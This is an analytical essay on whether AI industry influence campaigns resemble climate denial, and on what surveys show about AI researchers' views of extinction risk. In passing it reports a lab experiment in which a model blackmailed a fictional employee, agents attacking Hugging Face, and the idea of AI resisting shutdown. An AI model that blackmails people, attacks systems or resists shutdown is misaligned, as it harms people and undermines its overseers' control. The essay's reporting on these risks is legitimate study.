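*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the industry's conduct. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation, and the researchers combined the notes with earlier work on tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, paying for research, hyping a technology and complaining that rules are unfair.

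The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from the experts' collection and took 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people coded each article separately and settled their differences by discussion. They recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in 89 of the 100 articles.

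Those totals depend heavily on the coders' judgment and on which articles were chosen. Before discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection, which they had built around this subject, but in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Birhane and colleagues say they can't measure how much capture occurs. Their study shows which tactics reporters have described, so it is a useful checklist for other reporters. It can't show what companies privately believe, and news articles are unlikely to reveal a secret campaign that is still working.

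In 49 of the articles, the coders found arguments that they thought served to justify capture, and sorted them into 11 kinds. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Others were based on the national interest or competitiveness. None of the 11 is a claim that scientists are unsure whether AI is dangerous. The closest is that lawmakers don't understand the technology. These arguments look more like the Senate's objection to the Kyoto treaty, which was mainly about cost, than like the American Petroleum Institute's plan to raise doubts about climate science.

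One of the 27 mechanisms, "undermining risks/harms", comes close to manufactured doubt. But it covers disregarding or minimising a danger as well as hiding it, so a company that sincerely thinks a risk is small would be counted with one that hid a bad result. Another, "ethics washing", covers companies that pose as guardians of safety but do little about it. A company could therefore be counted either for downplaying the danger or for talking about it insincerely.

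### Election money for and against regulation

Two networks with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the 2026 American midterm elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that one network, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The other, Public First Action, supports safety rules for AI and has received $40 million from Anthropic.

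The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

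Very little of this money paid for arguments about whether AI is dangerous. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI at all. Leading the Future funded advertisements for a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas described as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs did the same, praising or criticising Trump depending on the audience. When Leading the Future began, it made an argument about policy, promising to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States or delay AI's benefits, as Fortune (2025) reported. An advertisement that never mentions AI can't mislead viewers about what experts think of AI, though it can hide why its sponsor cares who wins.

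The networks differ in how much they disclose. Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it has to name its donors. Public First Action is a "social welfare" non-profit and does not have to, although Anthropic announced its gifts to the group and, according to Sledge, barred their use on elections. Leading the Future also has a sister non-profit, Build American AI, and the best evidence of concealment concerns that group and the contractors around it.

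### Paid influencers and invented people

In the spring of 2026, a marketing agency offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote Build American AI's message, and she wrote about the offer for WIRED instead. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist critical of the industry, she found that agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. In this case, the side that opposes regulation was paying people to spread alarm, but the alarm was about China.

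A "Michael Chen" from the news site The Wire by Acutus emailed the advocacy group Encode to request comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee, and would accept them only in writing. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (April 2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. A detection program classified 69 percent of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly so, and the site's public code included a field for questions to suggest to an "AI interviewer". The roughly 15 percent of articles that dealt with AI attacked states that were regulating it and blamed the language of journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI.

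It is less clear who was behind the site. Model Republic connected it to a Republican public relations firm whose clients included Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism fairly called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Later coverage, such as Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), put the PR firm in the headline. In its denial, Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. Somebody working for the network had therefore used the site, but it remains unclear who knew about it.

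Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who wrote the Acutus investigation, also traced two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle and predicted an AI apocalypse within a year. According to Obsolete, the two journalists connected both accounts to Build American AI. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes the accounts more loosely, as tied to people connected to Leading the Future. If the link is real, "John Doomer" is the clearest example of manufactured alarm on either side, and its creators wanted to discredit the alarm.

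The largest of these operations came to light in November. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell followed tracking links in posts on X and concluded that a marketing company, Urban Legend, had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles about AI. Most of the posts didn't disclose any payment. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that selling chips to China was good policy. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", and only three urged caution about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

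Most of this evidence comes from advocates. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and one reader of the Acutus investigation asked it to disclose its own funding. The tracking links and website code are still better evidence than a list of shared donors, because other people can check them.

In June 2026 OpenAI said that Brockman had given to Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group" speaks for the company. Transformer replied in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that the statement left out the role of OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, who had advised on setting up the network. Lehane told WIRED that he was no longer involved in running it. Reporters can accurately say that OpenAI's president funds the network, but they can't yet say that the company does.

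### Disputes over company research

The oil companies' worst offence was contradicting their own scientists, so disputes between AI companies and their researchers are more relevant to the comparison than election advertising is.

In December 2025 WIRED reported complaints that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems, and a spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous. If the complaints are right, OpenAI was holding back unwelcome findings, close to what the oil companies did. But the findings would be about jobs and the economy,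 and nobody has produced a suppressed study to compare with the company's public statements.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 relates more directly to catastrophic risk. According to the Associated Press, the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. Even if the researchers are right about why they were dismissed, that wouldn't prove that OpenAI had hidden a particular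 danger. But they fear that the company's handling of the affair has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly, which would make hidden dangers more likely in future.

A company can also shape the evidence without silencing anyone, for example by publishing only some internal studies or choosing which outsiders to work with, according to research cited by Birhane and colleagues. Universities aren't a complete safeguard. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) describes a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. A reporter looking for an independent expert should ask even professors about their funding.

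### The billion-dollar claim

Sacks took his figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI coverage who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction risk. She traces much of their money to a few rich donors connected with effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She says these donors have given more than $1 billion in total.

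The total may well be right, but Sacks misdescribes what the money paid for. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt's figure covers efforts to study or reduce the risk as well as to publicise it. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation and the largest donor, has funded technical research on making AI safe. Calling all of this spending propaganda would be like calling every climate science grant advertising for a carbon tax. The foundation replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the foundation supported nonpartisan work on managing them.

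Sacks also cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what donors achieved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better point to Roytburg. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and that if donors' money had caused the public's fears, people would probably worry more about extinction.

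Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case when she says that this is a top-down movement. A few donors fund many organisations, so a reporter who quotes people from three of those organisations may be quoting three people funded by the same donor. Reporters therefore have reason to disclose the funding and look for experts outside the network, but the shared funding doesn't show that anyone in the network is exaggerating.

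### Reporters on donors' money

Donors also pay some of the journalists who cover AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also publishes Transformer, pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for several months. Time has hosted four of these reporters, and Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have hosted others, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025).

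In October 2025, NBC News published an article by a Tarbell fellow in its newsroom. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits, which considered the subpoenas intimidation. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the author and had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story as one of OpenAI's critics. The complaint did not dispute the story's facts. NBC then added a disclosure.

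OpenAI was right that NBC should have told its first readers that an organisation in the story helped to fund the author's employer. But the facts did not depend on the author, because Fortune (2025) had published a similar account from Encode, one of the non-profits, five days earlier. Fortune also quoted Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who warned publicly that his company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

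The funding was never secret. The Future of Life Institute's web page *Tarbell* (2025) records a $150,000 grant to Tarbell for a separate programme that pays established journalists to report on AI's harms. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Tarbell's donors by name, and Transformer tells its readers that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Even Dossier's thoroughly hostile *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* concedes that the stories Tarbell pays for carry a line disclosing the funding.

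Tarbell says that its donors have no say in what its fellows write, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors direct the fellows. That answers the suspicion that donors control the stories directly, but donors could still get more worried coverage if the programme picks reporters who are already worried. Tarbell says it selects on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Yet a notice recruiting fellows for 2025–26 described the ideal applicants as concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. In a fundraising appeal on the site Manifund, Tarbell also listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the problems with coverage. Tarbell has stated its point of view openly, and newsrooms that host its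 fellows should tell readers about it.

The AI companies fund journalism too. OpenAI and Microsoft put up $10 million in cash and credits in 2024 for a programme that places AI fellows in newsrooms, as ProPublica noted when it joined. OpenAI has since bought a technology talk show, and Lehane told Semafor that the agreement guarantees editorial independence. Tarbell gives the same assurance, and readers have reason to want the funding disclosed in both cases.

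### Companies that warn about their own product

Several AI companies have publicly discussed the dangers of their own technology, which the oil companies never did. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement on extinction risk. Anthropic published the experiment in which its model blackmailed a fictional employee, and OpenAI was fairly open about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Many AI researchers also write about the danger on social media, so reporters can learn their views without waiting for a lawsuit.

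Obsolete suggests this is because AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other work, so a company that hid something like the Hugging Face attack would risk turning them against it. Exxon's climate scientists had much less power, because the company could sell oil without them. This protection depends on researchers being willing to speak, so the dismissals at OpenAI matter beyond the three people involved.

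Leaders of other companies have dismissed the danger. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and compared it to a microwave oven. In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord overhyped. The industry therefore has no common line like the one the tobacco companies agreed on at the Plaza Hotel.

A company can be open about a danger and still oppose regulation. OpenAI's leaders have warned of extinction, and its president funds a network that fights candidates who want stricter rules. Critics can reasonably call this hypocrisy, but it isn't manufactured doubt, because the network can succeed by persuading people that regulation would cost too much or help China, even if they don't believe AI is safe. A newsroom that looked only for denial of the science, as it learned to do with climate, would miss this campaign.

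### Asking for more evidence

Tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research, so some advocates of AI regulation distrust anyone who does the same. Hiscott argues that it makes no sense to wait for clear proof of harm when most safety tests take place in artificial conditions and the AI companies that do much of the research have become more secretive about it. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

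"Always" goes too far, because Green's rule would condemn anyone who asked for proof of a danger that turned out not to exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want better evidence before governments restrict AI, but they publish their reasons and say which safeguards they would accept in the meantime. Hiscott herself says the comparison with tobacco is imperfect because some AI industry leaders call attention to the risks, though she suspects this may help them influence their own regulation.

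Her proposals offer a more practical way to judge the request. She separates rules about what companies may build from rules that make them register their models, record risky behaviour and monitor the effects. The second kind would produce the missing evidence. Someone who says the evidence is too weak for restrictions but supports the second kind is probably asking in good faith. A company that says the evidence is too weak while refusing to let outsiders collect it deserves the suspicion that tobacco companies earned. It could still have an honest objection, such as the cost of compliance for small developers, but then it should argue about that cost instead of the strength of the evidence.

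### The tests applied to both sides

The climate papers suggested four signs of a manufactured campaign. Applied to AI, these signs give different results for people who play down the danger than for people who warn of it.

| Sign | Playing down AI's dangers | Warning of AI's dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge contradicts public statements | Unknown. No internal papers comparable to the oil industry's have come out | Not met. Insiders and people who have left give the same warning |
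| Funders stay out of sight | Met for most of the influencers' posts. Not met for Leading the Future, which names its donors | Mostly not met. Tarbell names its donors, but NBC's disclosure came late and Public First Action can keep donors secret |
| The campaign peaks before a policy decision | Met, in the 2026 elections | Met, in the same elections |
| Claims return after experts have refuted them | Unknown for catastrophe | Unknown for catastrophe |

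There is a little evidence on the first sign. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg tried in 2014 to persuade Elon Musk to stop talking about the dangers of AI, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. That is a commercial motive for playing down the danger, but Zuckerberg has also publicly called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, so his private and public positions seem to match. Sam Altman's case is less clear. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but his 2024 blog post about the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. He may have changed his mind as he learned more, or he may have found the subject awkward as OpenAI grew, and only private papers from those years could show which.

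The evidence of sincerity is better for people raising the alarm. Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic, wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Sincere people can still be mistaken, and these tests don't measure whether a warning is true.

The fourth sign can't yet be applied to the main question, because no assessment has refuted either the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe or the claim that it won't.

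An editor has good grounds to print "paid influencers promoted the industry's case without saying so" and "the reporter's fellowship was funded by a critic of the company". The editor should not use "merchants of doubt", or an equivalent phrase about alarm, without a document showing that the people accused knew their claims were false.

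## How far AI experts agree

Newspapers can't report a consensus until someone has measured it. Climate researchers did this mainly by reading thousands of scientific papers and counting how many accepted that people were warming the planet. The evidence on AI researchers' views comes mostly from surveys, which can seem to contradict one another. In one survey, the typical researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 5 percent, while in another, only about 3 percent of researchers named extinction as their main worry.

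### What the 97 percent is a share of

The historian Naomi Oreskes published the first well-known count, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, in *Science* in 2004. She examined 928 abstracts of scientific papers published between 1993 and 2003. Three-quarters accepted the IPCC's view that people had caused most of the recent warming, though many only by implication, for instance by studying the effects of warming, and none disagreed with it. The other quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

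The famous 97 percent figure for the climate consensus comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, rated 11,944 abstracts published from 1991 to 2011.

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those taking a position |
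|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejected it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Called it uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Took no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | not counted |

The figure describes only the third of the papers that took a position, and it isn't a share of scientists. Critics objected that Cook and colleagues had discarded two-thirds of their evidence. But the team also asked authors to rate their own full papers, and 1,200 of them rated 2,142. The share taking no position fell to about 36 percent, and 97 percent of the rest accepted that humans are causing global warming. Many abstracts took no position because they were short and because scientists seldom restate what their colleagues take for granted.

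A better criticism is that only 64 abstracts said outright that people had caused most of the warming. The others that accepted the consensus said or implied that people were causing warming without saying how much. David Legates and colleagues counted only papers that met the strictest definition, found 41, and put the consensus at 0.3 percent of all the abstracts. That figure is misleading because it treats thousands of papers that never addressed the question as failing to agree. Only nine abstracts said outright that people had caused less than half of the warming.

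The economist Richard Tol pointed out that the volunteers had at first disagreed on a third of the abstracts. After correcting for errors, he put the consensus at about 91 percent. Cook and colleagues replied that his correction assumed about 300 dissenting papers that nobody could find. Tol accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supported a human cause.

Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry updated the count in 2021, in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*. They sampled 3,000 papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical ones among the 2,718 that dealt with climate. They put the consensus at 99.85 percent, counting papers with no position as agreeing. Excluding those papers lowers it only to about 99.5 percent.

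### What AI researchers answered in 2023 and 2024

Researchers have to ask AI experts for their views directly, because counting abstracts wouldn't work for AI. A paper on adapting to climate change assumes that the climate is changing, but a paper on making a chatbot faster implies nothing about whether AI could kill everyone.

The most widely cited answers come from an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey went to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, about 15 percent of those invited. Everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better than people, and randomly assigned groups also answered one of three questions about extinction.

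| Outcome whose probability researchers estimated | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of such machines is "extremely bad", for example extinction | 5% | 38% |

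The probability in the second row can't be higher than the one in the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the median doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, so when the share answering at least 10 percent rose from 47 to 51 percent, the median jumped from 5 to 10 percent. A headline based on the median would therefore make a small difference look large.

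The median also doesn't show how far apart the answers were. The mean for the first question was 16.2 percent because some researchers gave very high probabilities. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, nearly all the headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. More accurate headlines would have reported that nearly half of the researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more and about half put it at 5 percent or less.

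Two donors concerned about AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the survey. People worried about extinction may also have been more willing to answer it, which Grace and colleagues tried to prevent by paying participants and saying little about the content beforehand. Only about 10 percent of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists probably didn't dominate the sample, but most participants were estimating something they had not studied closely.

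Other answers give further reason for caution. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every job only by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed almost a millionfold depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events.

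In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had written AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes surveys that people started but didn't finish. Completed surveys came to 5.3 percent of invitations.

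| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's term. The open question can't establish that, because a researcher who thinks there is a one in ten chance of extinction may still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Some of the answers about malicious use may also have concerned catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus. The results do show that extinction is far from the first thing most AI researchers mention, which people who follow only the most outspoken commentators might not guess.

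Experts who are optimistic about AI overall may still take the risk of extremely bad outcomes seriously. In the 2024 survey, 87 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent.

### How dated these answers are

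Tech Brew (2025) noted that researchers had answered O'Donovan's questions before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before answering. By September 2026, Axios was reporting that AI had changed dramatically in a year through advances in autonomy, hacking and AI research.

Faster progress doesn't necessarily make researchers more pessimistic. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, the same as in 2016. The share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. Older figures may therefore be out of date, but newer ones won't necessarily be higher.

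More recent evidence is limited. The 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites is only a year newer than the one by Grace and colleagues. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, asked 241 AI models for their estimates but still used the researchers surveyed in 2023 as its human comparison. The models' answers aren't independent expert opinions, since the models learned from human writing.

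That same month, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 39 percent preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution, but the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, not the most advanced systems. Support for slowing down also doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

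### Why the experts disagree

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun puts it below 1 percent. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

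| Average agreement with the statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
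| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The answers fell into two broad outlooks. Some participants saw AI as a tool that has no goals and that its users can switch off. Others expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent and develop drives such as self-preservation. Field found that the first group knew less about safety research. About 63 percent of all participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would use some of the same means, such as avoiding being shut down. Only 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, and the paper's summary wrongly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

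Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing AI safety research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the causation could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

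Field's own experiment also counts against ignorance as the main cause of the disagreement. Participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology and in one case an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed. One passage can't replace an education in the subject, but if ignorance were the main cause, a clear explanation by a leading researcher should have had more effect. The sample was small, with about ten safety researchers at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

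### Agreement on some questions and not on others

Broad agreement exists on what deserves attention. In 2023, 70 percent of researchers thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. Only 17 percent of Field's participants thought that safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. Large majorities in the 2023 survey also thought several dangers deserved substantial or extreme concern over the following thirty years:

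- AI making it easy to spread false information (86 percent)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73 percent)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73 percent)

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, and only about 15 percent of the experts would leave this to technology companies. The 120 experts were the only ones who responded out of 8,000 invited, so the results are weak evidence about the profession as a whole, but they fit those of larger surveys.

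Experts can agree that a danger deserves attention without agreeing that it is likely, and the two kinds of agreement are easy to confuse. In Field's survey, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth of the participants must have believed both. The two views are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to warrant concern.

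Experts also disagree about whether current methods will lead to AGI. In Field's survey, 27 percent of participants thought they could. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought simply scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Yet in O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 51 percent of respondents considered AGI inevitable, presumably because many expected new methods. These surveys measured what researchers expected before the advances of 2026, so reporters shouldn't use them as evidence of what AI can do today.

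A journalist could accurately report that most AI researchers want more work on safety, and that many give extinction a probability too high to ignore but disagree widely about how high it is. Support for more safety work comes closest to a consensus, but at 70 percent it is well below the agreement among climate scientists on the cause of climate change.

### What a signature shows

Journalists often use open letters as evidence of what experts think. The best known, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), said that the world should make it a priority to keep AI from causing human extinction, and put the danger in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics. Its organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice such concerns, and it succeeded. After Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies signed it, nobody could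 truthfully say that only people on the fringe worried about extinction.

A list of signatures doesn't show how many experts disagree. The organisers count only the people who signed, and the others may have refused, ignored the email or never received it. A survey with a 15 percent response rate also has a serious gap, but its organisers at least know how many people they asked, and they record every answer.

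The 2023 statement also gives no probability. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent could sign it, because even that is a large risk when everyone's life is at stake, while someone who thinks it is 10 percent might refuse because the heads of AI companies had signed. Some signatories, such as Bill McKibben, were not experts on AI.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and tens of thousands of others. The list of signatories shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses political lines, but it is weak evidence of AI researchers' opinions. The conditions for lifting the ban also imply that there is not yet a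 scientific consensus on safety.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more informative because its signatories belong to a definite group. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. This is strong evidence that the concern is common inside the companies, though not that most employees share it. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but didn't say that anyone should do so yet.

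A long list of signatures doesn't show that experts agree. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees signed the Oregon Petition, which denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming caused by people. Very few were climatologists, and millions of Americans were qualified to sign. The petition's organisers hoped the signatures would be mistaken for expert opinion, and a newspaper that reported a thousand AI signatures as a consensus would be making the same mistake.

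### Who counts as an expert

In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 earth scientists. Of these, 82 percent said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, and among active climate specialists the share was 97 percent (75 of 77). The figure depended on who counted as an expert, but a large majority agreed under either definition.

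With AI, it can change the headline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a survey asks 200 people whether the chance of AI causing human extinction is at least 10 percent.

| Group | Said yes | Said no | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 general AI researchers | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| 20 AI safety researchers | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| All 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |

A newspaper can draw two different, accurate headlines from the same answers, depending on whom it counts as an expert. Most people who do AI research put the risk below 10 percent, but nine in ten of those who study the risks of AI put it at 10 percent or higher.

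The case for the narrower definition is that knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone an authority on how it might fail. Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, compares the two kinds of expertise to those of a software developer and a cybersecurity expert. The case against the narrower definition is that people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it, while those who find the idea silly work on something else. Climate scientists may also choose their field out of concern, but they can check their predictions against measured temperatures, and no comparable record exists for extinction.

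Survey results can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, but differences in wording, answer format and date may also have contributed to the gap.

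The views of other professions matter too. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, higher than the medians for AI experts and superforecasters. Only 15 of these specialists took part, and the plausible range for their median was 1.9 to 14 percent. In a survey of people who work in national security, described in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed 10 million people or more by 2050. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the 350 experts it surveyed split 46 to 54 percent on whether only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. This affects the risk of misuse, because it is harder to keep such systems from terrorists when more groups have them.

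Reporters don't need to use one definition of "AI expert" for every story. A microbiologist is better qualified than a programmer to judge whether a chatbot's instructions would help someone grow a dangerous virus, and a machine learning researcher is better qualified to judge whether a test of a model's behaviour was sound. Nobody is as clearly qualified to estimate the probability of extinction. A reporter who uses a survey figure for it should state who answered, when, how many of those invited took part, and whether other kinds of expert answered differently. In Field's survey, safety researchers, academics and people in industry each agreed on average that catastrophic risks deserve technical researchers' concern, but the groups split over whether people overstate those risks. An editor could report the first result as the view of AI experts, but would have to report the second group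 by group.

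## What evidence stands behind the two risks

Knowing how many experts hold a view is of little use without knowing why they hold it. Climate scientists who attribute global warming to human activity can point to physics, measurements and old forecasts that came true. AI researchers have good measurements of what current systems do, but estimating the chance of extinction requires reasoning well beyond them.

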